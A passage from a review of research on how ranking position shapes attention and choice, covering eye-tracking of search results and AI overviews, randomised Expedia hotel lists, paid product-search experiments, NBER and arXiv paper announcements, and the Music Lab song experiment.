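Reversing a page moves every result, so a low success rate could come from the poor results at the top or from the best result being too far down. Guan and Cutrell (2007), in *An Eye Tracking Study of the Effect of Target Rank*, controlled the position of the best result. For each of 12 tasks, they chose a query for Microsoft's search engine and put the best result in first, second, fourth, fifth, seventh or eighth place. Each of the 18 participants, aged 18 to 50, did six tasks that asked for a particular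 website and six that asked for a fact, with each set using every position once.

| Place of the right answer | Finding a website: looked at it | Finding a website: clicked it | Finding a fact: looked at it | Finding a fact: clicked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 100% | 78% | 94% | 89% |
| 2nd | 89% | 83% | 94% | 33% |
| 4th | 72% | 39% | 89% | 17% |
| 5th | 56% | 33% | 44% | 17% |
| 7th | 56% | 33% | 39% | 6% |
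| 8th | 56% | 22% | 22% | 0% |

Part of the decline occurred because many people never saw an answer near the bottom. But higher up, most people who looked at the answer didn't click it. When the answer to a factual question was in second place, 17 of the 18 people looked at it and only six clicked it. In fourth place, 16 looked and three clicked. People also looked at the right answer for about as long in the factual tasks as in the website tasks, so they hadn't merely glanced past it.

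This is the clearest separation of attention from choice in the early eye-tracking work. It fits poorly with what Agarwal and colleagues estimated from Gmail and Google Drive, that people who examine a relevant result are about equally likely to click it at any position. People searching their own mail can usually recognise the message they want, but someone looking for a fact may be unable to tell from a snippet whether the page has the answer, and so has more reason to rely on rank. When people were looking for a particular website, which they could often identify by its name and address on the results page, they clicked it in second place almost as often as they looked at it.

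Guan and Cutrell propose that people trusted the search engine so much that they overrode their own judgment of which results were relevant. In a questionnaire afterwards, participants agreed strongly that they expected to find what they wanted in the top five results, averaging 5.8 on a seven-point scale. The questionnaire measured belief directly, which most of these experiments don't do, but it covered search engines in general and not the particular links people clicked.

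*Trustworthiness Evaluations of Search Results* (2023) contrasts that explanation with another, that people click near the top to save effort. Someone who had already looked at the right answer in second place didn't need to scroll to find it. Trying the top link first may still have been easier, because opening a page and coming back takes a few seconds, while judging several snippets carefully takes thought. Guan and Cutrell's figures cover only the first visit to the results page, so someone who opened the top link, returned and then chose correctly would count as having missed the answer.

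Glick, Seabright and colleagues used click data to weigh the two explanations. They found that rank works partly by directing people's limited attention, but mainly because people rely on the search engine's reputation when they don't know the website's. This agrees with Guan and Cutrell's reading of the factual tasks, but it doesn't show how often such reliance is a mistake. Guan and Cutrell had secretly moved the right answer, and on an ordinary page the top link would more often have been right.

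### Reading order and the shape of the page

People often look at search results out of order. Granka, Feusner and Lorigo describe an analysis that traced the full path of people's eyes across results pages. In only about a fifth of cases did people view the results in strict order without going back. In about two thirds, they looked at some result before they had seen all those above it. They usually skipped only one result at a time, and they looked at only about three results on average. Most people therefore started near the top and stopped early, as the cascade model predicts, but they moved between results in a less orderly way than it assumes.

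Heatmaps overlay many people's combined fixations on an image of the page, which hides how differently individuals read it. They typically show a triangle or a letter F in the top left corner, because people read the first result most fully and each later one less. Granka, Feusner and Lorigo compare two people who saw an identical page. One glanced at fewer than three results before clicking, while the other read nearly all of them closely.

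The list format contributes to the pattern. When the same results appear in a grid, people spread their attention more evenly and more often choose a trustworthy source that a list would have put at the bottom. A grid puts more results within easy reach and makes it less clear which one the search engine ranks highest. Designers can therefore reduce the position effect without changing the results, but the comparison doesn't show whether the easier access or the less obvious ranking is responsible.

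### AI overviews at the top of the page

Search engines now often place an *AI overview*, a generated summary, above the list of links. Allawati, McKay and colleagues (2026), in *An Eye Tracking Study*, recorded how 36 people in Melbourne used such pages in late 2025. Each participant did ten tasks, such as finding how much the average American gives to charity in a year. For each task, the researchers supplied the query and a copy of a Google results page with an overview above ten links. Participants could open the links and take as long as they liked, but couldn't search again.

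On average, participants spent 27.3 seconds looking at the overview and 14.8 seconds on all ten links together, although the links contained 2.8 times as many words. Per word, they spent 170 milliseconds on the overview, 99.5 on the first link, 70 on the second and 55 on the third. These averages leave out people who never looked at a given link. Only 25 of the 36 participants looked at the tenth, so the figures for the lower links overstate the attention they received.

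The overview's advantage over the links depended on the task. When people looked up a simple fact, they spent 32.9 seconds on the overview and 13.5 on the links. When they were trying to understand a topic, they spent 25.9 seconds on the overview and 18.5 on the links, a difference that could be due to chance.

People treated the links below the overview much as people had in earlier experiments. The first link got the most looks and clicks, and both declined down the list. Allawati and colleagues compared their recordings with those of Wu and colleagues, who in 2020 tested pages with only links and pages with a short direct answer above them.

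| Share of looking time | Links only | Direct answer above the links | AI overview above the links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer or overview | – | 50% | 59% |
| First link | 31% | 20% | 9% |
| Second link | 21% | 9% | 6% |
| Third link | 16% | 5% | 4% |

The first link below an overview got about as much attention as the fourth or fifth link on a page without one. The two experiments had different participants, tasks and page designs, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

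The experiment can't establish whether the overview attracts attention because it is at the top, since it was at the top of every page. The overview was also continuous text that often answered the question, while the links came with snippets, which are fragments that help someone decide whether to open a page. People may read an answer more closely than a fragment wherever it appears. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to show some people the overview further down, with something else at the top. Allawati and colleagues suggest testing other positions.

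Allawati and colleagues offer one argument that content matters. In an earlier eye-tracking study by Buscher and colleagues, people paid more attention to the first result than to the advertisements above it. If the top of the page attracted the most attention regardless of what was there, the advertisements should have received more. Allawati and colleagues therefore suspect that their participants read the overviews partly out of interest.

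The comparison shows that a high position isn't enough to hold people's attention, but it is much weaker evidence of how much a high position helps. Many people have learned to skip advertisements, and something they aren't used to skipping may benefit greatly from the same position. In the Melbourne experiment, participants spent about four times as long looking at the part of the page they could see without scrolling as at the rest, so far fewer people might have looked at an overview placed further down.

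### Longer looks and stated trust

Participants in Melbourne gave the overview most of their attention, but they didn't trust it more than the links. Of the 33 who answered a written question at the end, 15 found the links more trustworthy, 12 found the overview more trustworthy, and six gave mixed answers or saw no difference. Fifteen found the overview more useful, and 12 found the links more useful. With so few people, neither split shows a clear preference. Still, if attention were a good measure of trust, many more participants should have found the overview more trustworthy.

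Several participants explained how attention and trust could differ. Those who trusted the overview mostly praised its convenience. Eight people said it needed checking, and some said they had used the links to check it. The same person may therefore read an overview closely because it is quick and then read a link because it seems more reliable. Allawati and colleagues asked about trust only once, after all ten tasks, and did not report whether the people who looked longest at the overviews also trusted them more.

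Long looks can be a sign of difficulty. Participants spent more time on the links when they rated the results as less relevant, and the students at Cornell and in Germany looked at more of the page when the researchers had reversed the order of the results. Trust in a ranking may show up as a short look, since someone who is confident in the top result has little reason to keep reading. The early researchers inferred trust from people clicking a worse result after seeing a better one, which is stronger evidence than time alone but still requires inferring belief from behaviour.

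Nearly all the participants in these experiments were young and well educated. In Melbourne, three quarters were under 29 and more than two thirds had a master's degree or a doctorate. People like these probably search more skilfully than average, and such samples can't show whether less practised searchers depend more on rank or look at less of the page.

The search pages were also less realistic because only the Cornell students wrote their own queries and could freely replace a bad one. In Guan and Cutrell's experiment, people abandoned the results and tried a new query 15 per cent of the time when the link to the website they wanted was low on the page. The German and Australian participants could not do this, so they may have read poor pages more patiently than they would at home.

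In the Melbourne study, copying the pages may have directly affected trust. Google's overviews linked to their sources, but Allawati and colleagues removed the links because they didn't work with the eye-tracking equipment. Four participants then gave the lack of sources as a reason to distrust the overview.

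## Experiments that shuffle product rankings

Eye-tracking experiments show what people look at before they click, but the participants bought nothing. Online shops record purchases as well as clicks, so when a shop puts its products in random order, researchers can measure how position affects both. Economists have also paid people to shop from artificial lists, where the researchers control the order of the products and what the shoppers know about that order.

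### Hotels in random order

The Expedia data that Ursu analysed cover eight months of hotel searches in 2012 and 2013. Expedia did not tell travellers that some lists were in random order. A hotel's position affected whether travellers opened it, but not how likely they were to book it once they had opened it.

Greminger's *Trade-Offs Between Ranking Objectives* (2021) used 51,510 of the random-order searches. The average list had 26 hotels. Travellers opened 1.14 of them on average, and 8 per cent made a booking. According to the online appendix (Greminger, 2026), moving a hotel up one place raised its chance of a click by 0.14 percentage points and of a booking by 0.0085.

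The second number is much smaller because few travellers booked anything. The average hotel on these lists had roughly a 4.3 per cent chance of a click and a 0.3 per cent chance of a booking, so moving up one place raised each by about 3 per cent in relative terms. The two relative gains should match if a high position increases bookings only by attracting clicks.

Extra clicks were less likely to lead to bookings near the top of the list, where position matters most. Moving a hotel from fourth place to first raised the chance of a click by 5.4 percentage points and the chance of a booking by 0.22 points, or about four extra bookings for every 100 extra clicks. Further down the list, there were about six extra bookings for every 100 extra clicks. Some people who click on a top hotel may be less serious about booking it, but there were too few bookings to be sure.

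Ursu's finding about opened hotels also has a weakness that shuffling can't remove. Random ordering makes the hotels listed first comparable with those listed twentieth, but it doesn't make the hotels people open in those positions comparable. Someone who opens the twentieth hotel has probably scrolled past many others and may be keener to book, or the hotel may have looked unusually good. Either would raise the booking rate for opened hotels near the bottom and could hide a small advantage for those at the top.

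Most travellers also opened only one hotel. The data therefore contain a lot of evidence about whether people book a hotel they have inspected, but little about whether position influences their choice between two hotels after inspecting both.

### The price of one place

Ursu estimated the position effect in dollars by fitting Weitzman's search model to the randomly ordered lists, letting the search cost vary with position. The model also estimates how strongly travellers respond to price, so the effect of position can be converted into money. Ursu put the average at $2.64 per position in the 2016 dissertation and lowered it to $1.92 in the version published in 2018.

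The average hotel in Greminger's random-order searches cost about $172 a night, so $1.92 is roughly 1 per cent of the price. Earlier studies of hotel sites had no randomly ordered lists and produced estimates as high as $35. Some had tried to correct statistically for good hotels tending to appear near the top. Ursu's lower figure suggests that, even after such corrections, the estimated position effect often includes some of the hotels' own appeal, although the studies also differed in their models and data.

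The $1.92 is an average over the list, and in Greminger's figures a place near the top is worth much more than one further down. The estimate also depends on the assumption that position matters only through its effect on search cost.

### Advertisements that push hotels down

Ursu considered three ways a high position could help a hotel. It could make the hotel easier to inspect, raise travellers' expectations before they open its page, or make them value the hotel more after they read about it. Travellers who opened a hotel's page booked at about the same rate whatever its position, which counts against the third. To separate the first two, Ursu used *opaque offers*, which are advertisements for a discounted room in an unnamed hotel. Expedia often inserted these at certain places in its lists.

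An opaque offer placed just above the fifth hotel in a list moves that hotel one line down the page but leaves it fifth among the hotels, so a traveller who takes the order as a sign of quality has no reason to think less of it. Travellers were still less likely to open a hotel that an offer had pushed down than a hotel with the same rank on a list without the offer. Ursu concluded that a high rank lowers search costs and does not raise expectations.

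The first half of that conclusion has better support than the second. The test shows that a hotel gets fewer clicks when it appears lower on the page, even if its rank among the hotels stays the same. It can't show what would happen if that rank changed, which is when expectations should matter. Part of the loss may also have come from travellers who preferred the discounted offers, regardless of the hotel's position.

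### Which hotels gain most from a high place

Greminger found that cheap and appealing hotels gain the most from moving up, so a single dollar figure does not fit every hotel. If two hotels differ only by $100 a night in price, moving up one place raises the chance of a click by about 0.05 percentage points less for the more expensive one, a large difference given that the average gain is 0.14 points. An extra star adds about 0.03 points to the gain.

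Greminger's scrolling model, described earlier, explains why. In an invented example, half of all travellers scroll as far as tenth place. A hotel that 20 per cent of travellers would open if they saw it has a click rate 10 percentage points lower in tenth place than in first. For a hotel that only 2 per cent would open, the difference is one point, because most travellers who missed it would have ignored it anyway.

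Greminger's results suggest that many travellers never discover good hotels placed low in the list. If travellers saw the whole list before opening anything, as Weitzman's model assumes, an outstanding bargain would attract clicks even at the bottom, and position would matter more for mediocre hotels than for good ones, which is the opposite of what Greminger found.

### Rankings for buyers and for revenue

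If Expedia earns a percentage of each booking, its revenue depends on both the price and the number of bookings. Putting expensive hotels at the top raises the average price but reduces the number of bookings, because cheaper hotels gain more bookings from a high position. Greminger simulated two new rankings to find out which effect is stronger. One is meant to give travellers the best value after accounting for the effort of searching, and the other builds the list from the bottom up to raise revenue.

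| Change from a random order | Expedia's own ranking | Ranking to serve buyers | Ranking to raise revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of bookings | +5.4% | +17.3% | +15.5% |
| Average price of a booking | −0.6% | −4.5% | +0.8% |
| Revenue | +4.8% | +12.0% | +16.3% |
| Benefit to buyers, per booking | $2.70 | $8.15 | $5.65 |

Compared with the buyers' ranking, the revenue ranking earns more but leaves buyers $2.50 worse off per booking. It still serves buyers better than Expedia's own ranking did. A site paid by commission earns nothing from an expensive hotel that nobody books, so it has good reason to put appealing hotels near the top.

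These simulations assume that travellers don't notice the new ranking. Greminger found that the differences between the rankings stay small even when travellers learn about it and adjust. A ranking designed for revenue therefore doesn't necessarily harm travellers who don't know its purpose. But the simulations leave out other income, such as from sponsored placements, which could give a site reasons to promote worse hotels.

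Researchers using the same Expedia data have disagreed about how much the interests of buyers and sites conflict. In the dissertation, Ursu estimated that ranking hotels by their expected value to travellers would almost double consumer welfare, an average benefit of $28.69, and increase bookings and revenue. But Greminger notes that revenue fell in three of the four destinations that the published analysis treated separately.

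In *Online Search and Optimal Product Rankings*, Compiani and colleagues argue that a site can help buyers most by promoting "diamonds in the rough", products that are much better than they look on the list. A site seeking immediate revenue would favour products with high margins. Greminger reports that Compiani and colleagues find a substantial conflict between the two aims. Still, the ranking designed to help buyers earned more than Expedia's own ranking.

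The models also differ on why a better order helps. Ursu attributed at least 40 per cent of the $28.69 to lower search costs. In Greminger's simulation, the buyers' ranking saves each person who books about seven cents' worth of scrolling, which accounts for almost none of the $8.15. Shuffling the lists shows that position matters, but estimates of what buyers would gain from a new ranking depend on what the researcher assumes about how people search.

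### Paying people to search a list

Expedia's travellers may have expected the best hotels to come first even when the order was random. In the experiment introduced earlier, Fong and colleagues removed that expectation for one group by telling them the order was random. They recruited participants in the United States through the research platform Prolific and kept 961 for the analysis.

Each task showed ten products in a vertical list. Every product had a visible bonus, averaging 20 points, and a hidden bonus, averaging 40 points and varying much more. Clicking on a product revealed its hidden bonus and cost one point. Participants then chose one product and earned the sum of its two bonuses. They did this ten times, and 400 points were worth a dollar.

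The visible bonus did not predict the hidden one and was unrelated to position. If position had no effect, participants who saw the products in random order should have opened the one with the highest visible bonus first. Fong and colleagues could therefore express the position effect in points, by measuring how much visible bonus people gave up to open a product placed higher.

| Order of the products | What participants knew | Visible points that offset one place down | Average earnings per task |
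|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Nothing about the order | 0.3 | 66.4 |
| Random | The order was random | 0.3 | 67.2 |
| Better hidden bonuses usually nearer the top | Nothing about the order | 0.55 | 68.4 |

For participants shown products in a random order, moving a product down one place reduced the chance of a click as much as taking 0.3 points off its visible bonus. This was true even of people who knew the order was random. They opened the product with the highest visible bonus first in only 44 per cent of tasks.

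Fong and colleagues call this remaining effect a search cost. It may come mostly from participants' habit of reading from the top and from paying less attention to later products. Some participants may also have forgotten or disbelieved what they had read about the order. Scrolling probably had little to do with it, because participants with a standard screen could see all ten products at once. Each click also deducted the same number of points wherever the product was.

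Participants didn't seem to start out trusting rank. The two random groups behaved alike, and in the first task the informative order produced no larger position effect than a random one. The third group, which saw the informative order, developed a larger position effect as participants discovered that higher products tended to have better hidden bonuses. They also earned the most, so following the order was sensible.

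Fong and colleagues attribute 65 per cent of the difference in clicks between first and tenth place in the informative order to belief and 35 per cent to search cost. On the average values in the table, however, search cost accounts for slightly more than half of the effect, since 0.3 of the 0.55 points remained without belief. Belief has a larger share when first place is compared with tenth because participants had mainly learned to open the top product.

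These proportions apply to a task in which the order strongly predicted quality. People would have less reason to trust a less informative ranking, but they might trust a site they have used for years much more than participants could learn to trust one in ten tasks.

### When the order changed without notice

Fong and colleagues' second experiment had 3,533 participants, who each completed 15 tasks with 20 products. One group saw an informative order throughout, and another saw an order they knew was random. Four groups started with the informative order, which changed without warning after five or ten tasks. It became random for two of these groups, while for the other two, the products with the two lowest hidden bonuses moved to the top and the rest followed in the informative order.

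In the first task with a random product order, after ten with an informative order, participants were as likely to open the top product as people who still had an informative order, and 50 per cent more likely than people who knew the order was random.

This leftover trust is a problem for the usual interpretation of the Expedia experiment. Travellers didn't know their list was random and may have seen it only once. Fong and colleagues cite evidence that Expedia's normal ranking put better-located hotels near the top, so travellers had some reason to favour the top hotels. The $1.92 can still be an estimate of what a higher position is worth while people trust the ranking, but it may overstate the effort of looking further down the list.

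Participants gradually adjusted to the new order. They opened more products after the change, apparently because the first one they tried was often disappointing. When the two worst products moved to the top, some people learned to start with the third, which was now usually the best. In the informative order, finding a good hidden bonus in one position made people more likely to open the product in that position next time, but not the products just above or below it.

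Participants' stated beliefs did not match their behaviour. Before and after the tasks, Fong and colleagues asked them to predict the hidden bonuses of the first, tenth and twentieth products. Even after the tasks, people who had seen an informative order were no more likely than other participants to predict different bonuses for the three positions. Fong and colleagues suggest that the reward for a correct answer was too small or that the question was confusing.

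Alternatively, participants may have got into the habit of opening the top product because it had worked well before, without forming a belief they could report. Either way, the experiment is good evidence that experience with a ranking changes what people choose, but weaker evidence about whether they consciously trust it.

In *Online Appendix to Consumer Inferences from Product Rankings*, Fong, Natan and Pantle report several checks on whether the small stakes and artificial products affected their results. When they roughly quadrupled the expected reward for searching, 1,328 new participants opened more products than earlier participants had, but favoured high positions about as much. Position effects were also similar in a version where a visible rating helped predict the hidden bonus, as a review score might.

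### What buyers lose when a site serves itself

A site that sells its own products may want to rank them above better ones, a practice known as *self-preferencing*. For *Self-Preferencing at Amazon*, Farronato, Fradkin and Mackay collected shoppers' searches through a browser extension and found that Amazon ranked its own brands higher than products that looked similar in the data. This advantage was 30 to 60 per cent as large as the one it gave sponsored products. Differences in quality that the data didn't record might explain the result, and researchers disagree about how common self-preferencing is.

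As mentioned earlier, Fong and colleagues made two estimates of what such a ranking costs buyers, 3.3 and 0.84 per cent of consumer surplus. Both came from simulated shoppers who completed five tasks with the informative order and then 25 with the two worst products on top:

- The higher estimate used clicks from the two tasks just after an unannounced switch to random order, and treated the whole position effect as search cost.
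- The lower estimate took search costs from people who knew the order was random, and let the simulated shoppers learn from what they found.

The higher estimate of search cost wrongly included the effect of people's trust in the ranking. As a result, the estimated difference in search cost between the first and twentieth products was 1.8 times as large as in the lower estimate.

Researchers can also overestimate how much shoppers trust a ranking. In another simulation, Fong and colleagues assumed that shoppers fully understood the informative order before it changed. Real participants had learned it slowly and clicked on the top products less than shoppers with full understanding would have. The model could fit these clicks only by treating lower products as easier to search than higher ones, and it then predicted that shoppers would gain 2.23 per cent if the worst products were on top.

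The figures of 3.3 and 0.84 per cent come from the 2024 version of the paper. Fong and colleagues have since published it in *Management Science* with the same main conclusions. The online appendix includes a much longer simulation, in which the order changes after 200 of 400 tasks.

The lower estimate is a poor guide to the harm on a real site. The simulated shoppers saw a product's exact value as soon as they clicked on it, and they searched 25 times under the new ranking. A traveller who books two hotels a year, and learns only on arrival that the room is noisy, would take far longer to notice that the ranking had become worse. Fong and colleagues also expect people to learn more slowly when quality is hard to judge. But shoppers on a real site differ in their tastes, so some may like the products it promotes.

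Greminger's more reassuring result applies to rankings on a site that takes the same percentage from every booking and so gains by showing hotels that people want. Fong and colleagues, by contrast, deliberately put the least valuable products first, which is closer to what a site might do if it earned much more from its own inferior goods.

### Attention, belief and judgement

Ursu's results seem to show that rank affects which hotels people open but not how they judge them after reading the details, but the evidence about judgement is limited because few Expedia travellers opened two hotels. In Fong and colleagues' first experiment, participants who opened at least two products chose the best one in 93 per cent of tasks. However, they only had to compare totals in points, which takes less judgement than comparing hotels and left almost no room for rank to affect their opinions.

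The summary also leaves out the judgement people make before they click. In the informative order, participants opened highly ranked products partly because they had learned to expect more from them. *The Effects of Ads on Beliefs and Implications for Consumer Search* (Dubé, Morozov and colleagues, 2026) found something similar for display ads, which changed people's beliefs about a product's price and quality even when the ads revealed neither. These new beliefs affected searches and purchases. Most of the effect came from making the product more visible, but a significant share came from the change in beliefs.

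Ursu therefore disagrees with Fong and colleagues about whether people's beliefs about the order matter, but less than their conclusions suggest. Hotels got fewer clicks when opaque offers pushed them down the page without changing their rank among the hotels, and people who knew the order was random still favoured the top. Both results support a role for search cost or attention. Only Fong and colleagues varied what people had reason to believe about the order, so their experiment is the better evidence on whether belief matters as well.

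In both settings, people could replace a guess based on rank with better information before they committed. A hotel's page shows its price, photographs and reviews, and a click in the experiment revealed the exact hidden bonus. This probably helps explain why rank had so little influence after the click. Such information protects people less from the influence of rank when it is hard to verify, or when they buy on a chatbot's advice without opening the product's page. It also can't help someone who never opens the page of a better hotel further down the list.

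## Lasting success from an early place: paper announcements and song lists

A hotel near the top of Expedia's list gained clicks and bookings while travellers were looking at the list. Lists of new research papers allow a longer follow-up, because each list is current for only a day or a week but other researchers may cite its papers for years. In a song chart, people's choices also determine the next ranking, so a song that is lucky early on may stay near the top.

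### A weekly list of economics papers

Every Monday the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) emails a list of its new working papers to more than 23,000 subscribers. Until 2015 it listed them by serial number, which staff gave each paper after completing administrative checks. Authors couldn't predict how long the checks would take, and the employee who compiled the list said no author had ever asked about the order. Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues (2017), in *It's Good to Be First*, found that papers in first place were no more likely than others to have a highly cited author.

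They then compared papers announced in the same week, about 20 per week on average. The paper listed first got 33 per cent more page views, 30 per cent more downloads and 27 per cent more citations. The citation figure is the least certain, since the data are compatible with anything from almost no gain to about twice that figure.

Second place brought no clear gain on any of the three measures. The last paper on the list got about 10 per cent more views and 17 per cent more downloads, but no clear gain in citations. Elsewhere on the list, views and downloads fell by about 1 per cent with each step down. Feenberg and colleagues think many subscribers skimmed the email and looked mainly at a few prominent places. Fatigue alone would have produced a gradual decline from the start. Subscribers at universities favoured the first paper almost as strongly as everyone else, so expertise did little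 to reduce the effect.

After these findings, the NBER began randomising the order of papers in each individual announcement in September 2015. Readers may still favour the paper listed first, but the same paper is no longer first for all of them.

### First by design and first by accident

Authors could influence the order in which their papers were listed on arXiv, an online archive where physicists post papers before journals publish them. The site announced new papers every weekday, roughly in order of arrival, with a daily deadline of 16:00 US Eastern time, so a paper that arrived just after the deadline went to the top of the next day's list. Haque and Ginsparg (2009) found that arXiv received five times as many astrophysics papers in the ten minutes after the deadline as in any ten minutes before 16:00 or after 16:30.

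Authors who rush to be first may do so with their best work, which would make first place look more valuable than it is. Haque and Ginsparg used submission times to separate the effect of position from the effect of this self-selection. In astrophysics, they treated papers submitted within ten minutes of the deadline as deliberately early, assumed that authors who submitted more than 30 minutes after it were indifferent to the order, and left out the papers in between. An indifferent author could still come first by accident if nobody had rushed that day, or if administrators had moved an earlier paper. For two fields of theoretical particle physics, they used a single cutoff of 20 minutes.

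Authors seemed to know which of their papers were strong. The median astrophysics paper in the early group had 20 citations several years later, compared with 9 in the indifferent group. But papers that came first by accident also did better than papers lower down. The table shows how much higher the median was for first place than for lower places.

| Field | Citations, all papers in first place | Citations, first by accident | Early downloads, all papers in first place | Early downloads, first by accident |
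|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astrophysics | +83% | +44% | +82% | +53% |
| Particle physics, more mathematical | +50% | +38% | +61% | +44% |
| Particle physics, closer to experiment | +100% | +71% | +58% | +46% |

These accidental positions were not fully random, because the time of day when people submit papers depends on where they live and how they work. In *Last but not Least*, Haque and Ginsparg (2010) checked whether geography could explain the citation gap. Papers from Asia tended to appear in the middle of the list and had fewer citations overall, but excluding them did not raise the median citation count for the middle positions.

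The same check weakened the evidence for a position effect in the more mathematical field. European papers there had a median of 12 citations when they came first by accident and 8 when they were in the middle of the list, while North American papers had medians of 12 and 11. European papers in first place had usually arrived late in the evening or at night, and Haque and Ginsparg suggest that people who habitually work that late may write papers that others cite more. Part of the apparent position effect could therefore be due to who wrote the papers. In the field closer to experiment, the gap was large on both continents, with medians of 14 and 8 for North American papers and 12 and 6 for European papers.

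Papers at the end of the list did almost as well as papers that were first by accident. In the field closer to experiment, both groups had a median of 12 citations, compared with 6 for papers in the middle. Just under a fifth of that field's web readers used a page that showed each day's papers in reverse, so they saw the last paper first. Other readers may have skimmed the middle and paid attention again near the end. The first few places had the most downloads, though.

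### More readers or a better opinion

Downloads and citations, like clicks, don't show whether readers thought the first paper was better or never looked at the rest, but the sizes of the gains are a clue. If a high place made researchers think better of a paper as well as notice it, citations should rise by more than views. At the NBER they rose by slightly less, as we would expect if the extra readers cited the paper at about the usual rate. This resembles Ursu's result for hotels, but it is weak evidence because the citation figure is uncertain. On arXiv, papers that got a high place by accident gained less in citations than in downloads in two fields, and more in the third.

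Readers of arXiv also had some reason to trust the order. Authors put strong papers at the top on purpose, so a regular reader could have learned that the first paper was usually worth opening. A paper that was first by accident would then have benefited from that expectation. NBER subscribers had no such reason to trust the order, though they may not have known how the NBER chose it. Neither study surveyed readers about what they believed.

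Haque and Ginsparg suggest that one day at the top could matter years later because the extra readers produce a few early citations, which lead other researchers to the paper, and some of those cite it too. They didn't follow individual readers to test this. They also mention a randomised trial by Davis and colleagues in which journals made some articles free to read. Those articles had more downloads than the others but no more citations a year later, so extra readers don't always lead to extra citations.

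### Forty-eight songs in parallel worlds

A single list can't show how a successful paper would have done if others had been lucky instead. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) solved this problem by running many copies of the same market at once. Their website, Music Lab, offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 people, most of whom came from a website for teenagers. Visitors chose a song from a menu, listened to it, rated it from one to five stars and could then download it for free.

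The site randomly put each visitor in one of nine groups, called worlds. About a fifth entered an independent world, where they saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest entered one of eight influence worlds, where they also saw how many earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world. The researchers used a song's share of downloads in the independent world to measure its appeal to these visitors, not its artistic merit.

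Salganik and colleagues ran the experiment twice. The first version showed the songs in a three-column grid, in random order for each visitor. The second showed them in a single column, sorted by downloads in the influence worlds and shuffled for each visitor in the independent world. The figures below come from *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012), a later analysis of the same data. Inequality is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all songs have equal shares of the downloads and approaches 1 if one song has them all. Unpredictability is the average difference between a song's shares in two worlds.

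| Version | Inequality, independent world | Inequality, influence worlds | Unpredictability, independent world | Unpredictability, influence worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random grid | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.5 points | 0.8 points |
| List sorted by downloads | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.4 points | 1.27 points |

The average song had about 2 per cent of the downloads, so a typical difference of 1.27 percentage points in a song's share between worlds is large. Salganik and colleagues found that the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

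The two versions differed in layout and audience as well as sorting. Salganik and colleagues report that women and girls made up 36 per cent of visitors to the grid and 74 per cent of visitors to the list, because the researchers had recruited the two groups from different parts of the teenagers' website. The new layout and audience can't explain the whole increase, since inequality was lower in the list's independent world than in the grid's. But the list's influence worlds differed from its independent world in two ways, since they showed download counts and put the popular songs at the top. A sorted list without counts, or a shuffled list with them, would have separated the two effects.

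### From rank to choice and back to rank

Even without the counts, a list sorted by popularity can turn a small lead into a lasting one. In an invented chart of two songs, Harvest and Lantern, 60 of every 100 visitors play whichever song is on top and the other 40 play the one below. Half of each song's listeners download it. One stray download puts Harvest on top. The next 100 visitors then download Harvest 30 times and Lantern 20 times, and the lead keeps growing. If the stray download had gone to Lantern instead, Lantern would have taken the lead and kept it.

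Now suppose Lantern is better, and 60 per cent of its listeners download it, compared with 45 per cent for Harvest. If Harvest starts on top, it gets 27 downloads per 100 visitors and Lantern gets 24, so the worse song stays ahead for good. If only 30 per cent of listeners download Harvest, it gets 18, and Lantern soon overtakes it. The top place brings one and a half times as many listeners, so a better song can overtake from the lower place only if its download rate is more than one and a half times the top song's.

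The real visitors did favour the top of the list. In the independent world of the list version, where the order was random and there were no counts, Krumme and colleagues found that people were more likely to play songs at the top, and also the very last song, than songs in the middle. They modelled the whole loop with the rule

chance of playing a song ∝ *V* × (α × *A* + *D*)

where *V* is the pull of the song's current place, *A* is the share of plays that its title attracts when place doesn't matter, and *D* is its downloads so far. Each play then leads to a download with a fixed probability that differs from song to song. Every download raises *D* and may move the song to a place with a larger *V*.

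Since the shares *A* add up to 1, α is the total number of downloads at which the counts matter as much as the titles. The best-fitting α was 900 for the grid and 200 for the list, in worlds that ended with about 1,000 downloads. Popularity therefore began to outweigh the titles much sooner in the sorted list.

The first few visitors to a sorted list had a large influence. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) repeated Music Lab with AI agents and recalculated the human results for comparison. They measured how well the downloads of the first 30 people in a world predicted those of the roughly 700 who followed. The correlation was 0.32 in the grid and 0.72 in the list. The correlation between a song's appeal and its overall share of downloads in the list was lower, at 0.56.

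### Playing a song and liking it

Music Lab recorded plays as well as downloads, so its data can partly separate attention from judgement, which citation counts can't. Krumme and colleagues conclude that popularity and place affected which songs people tried, but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it. Their direct evidence is thin. They show that songs with attractive titles were no more likely than others to be downloaded once played, but this comparison comes from the independent world, where nobody saw any counts.

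The totals that Salganik and colleagues published give this some support. In the list version, people downloaded 40 per cent of the songs they played in the influence worlds and 39 per cent in the independent world. In the grid version, the figures were 30 and 29 per cent. These averages could hide a rise for popular songs and a fall for unpopular ones. However, the model of Krumme and colleagues, which assumes that neither change occurred, produced an inequality of 0.52 for the sorted list, against 0.51 in the experiment. They had chosen α to fit such results, so the match shows only that their explanation could account for the inequality.

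As with the hotel pages on Expedia, the chance to judge a song before downloading it may have limited the influence of rank.

### How far good songs recover

Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd Astray*, tested the loop more severely by swapping the download counts of songs in pairs, so that weaker songs usually appeared more popular. The most appealing songs eventually recovered, but the false counts weakened the link between appeal and popularity, and people downloaded fewer songs overall.

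*Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (van de Rijt, 2019) reanalyses Music Lab and several other experiments and finds that the better option normally recovers from a poor start. An inferior option can hold its lead only if the next person's probability of choosing it is at least as high as the share of earlier people who chose it. Suppose that 15 per cent of people would choose it on their own, but 95 per cent of the first group happen to choose it. If later people compromise halfway between their own taste and the crowd's, 55 per cent of the next group choose it. Each group after that sees a smaller majority and follows it less, until the better option leads.

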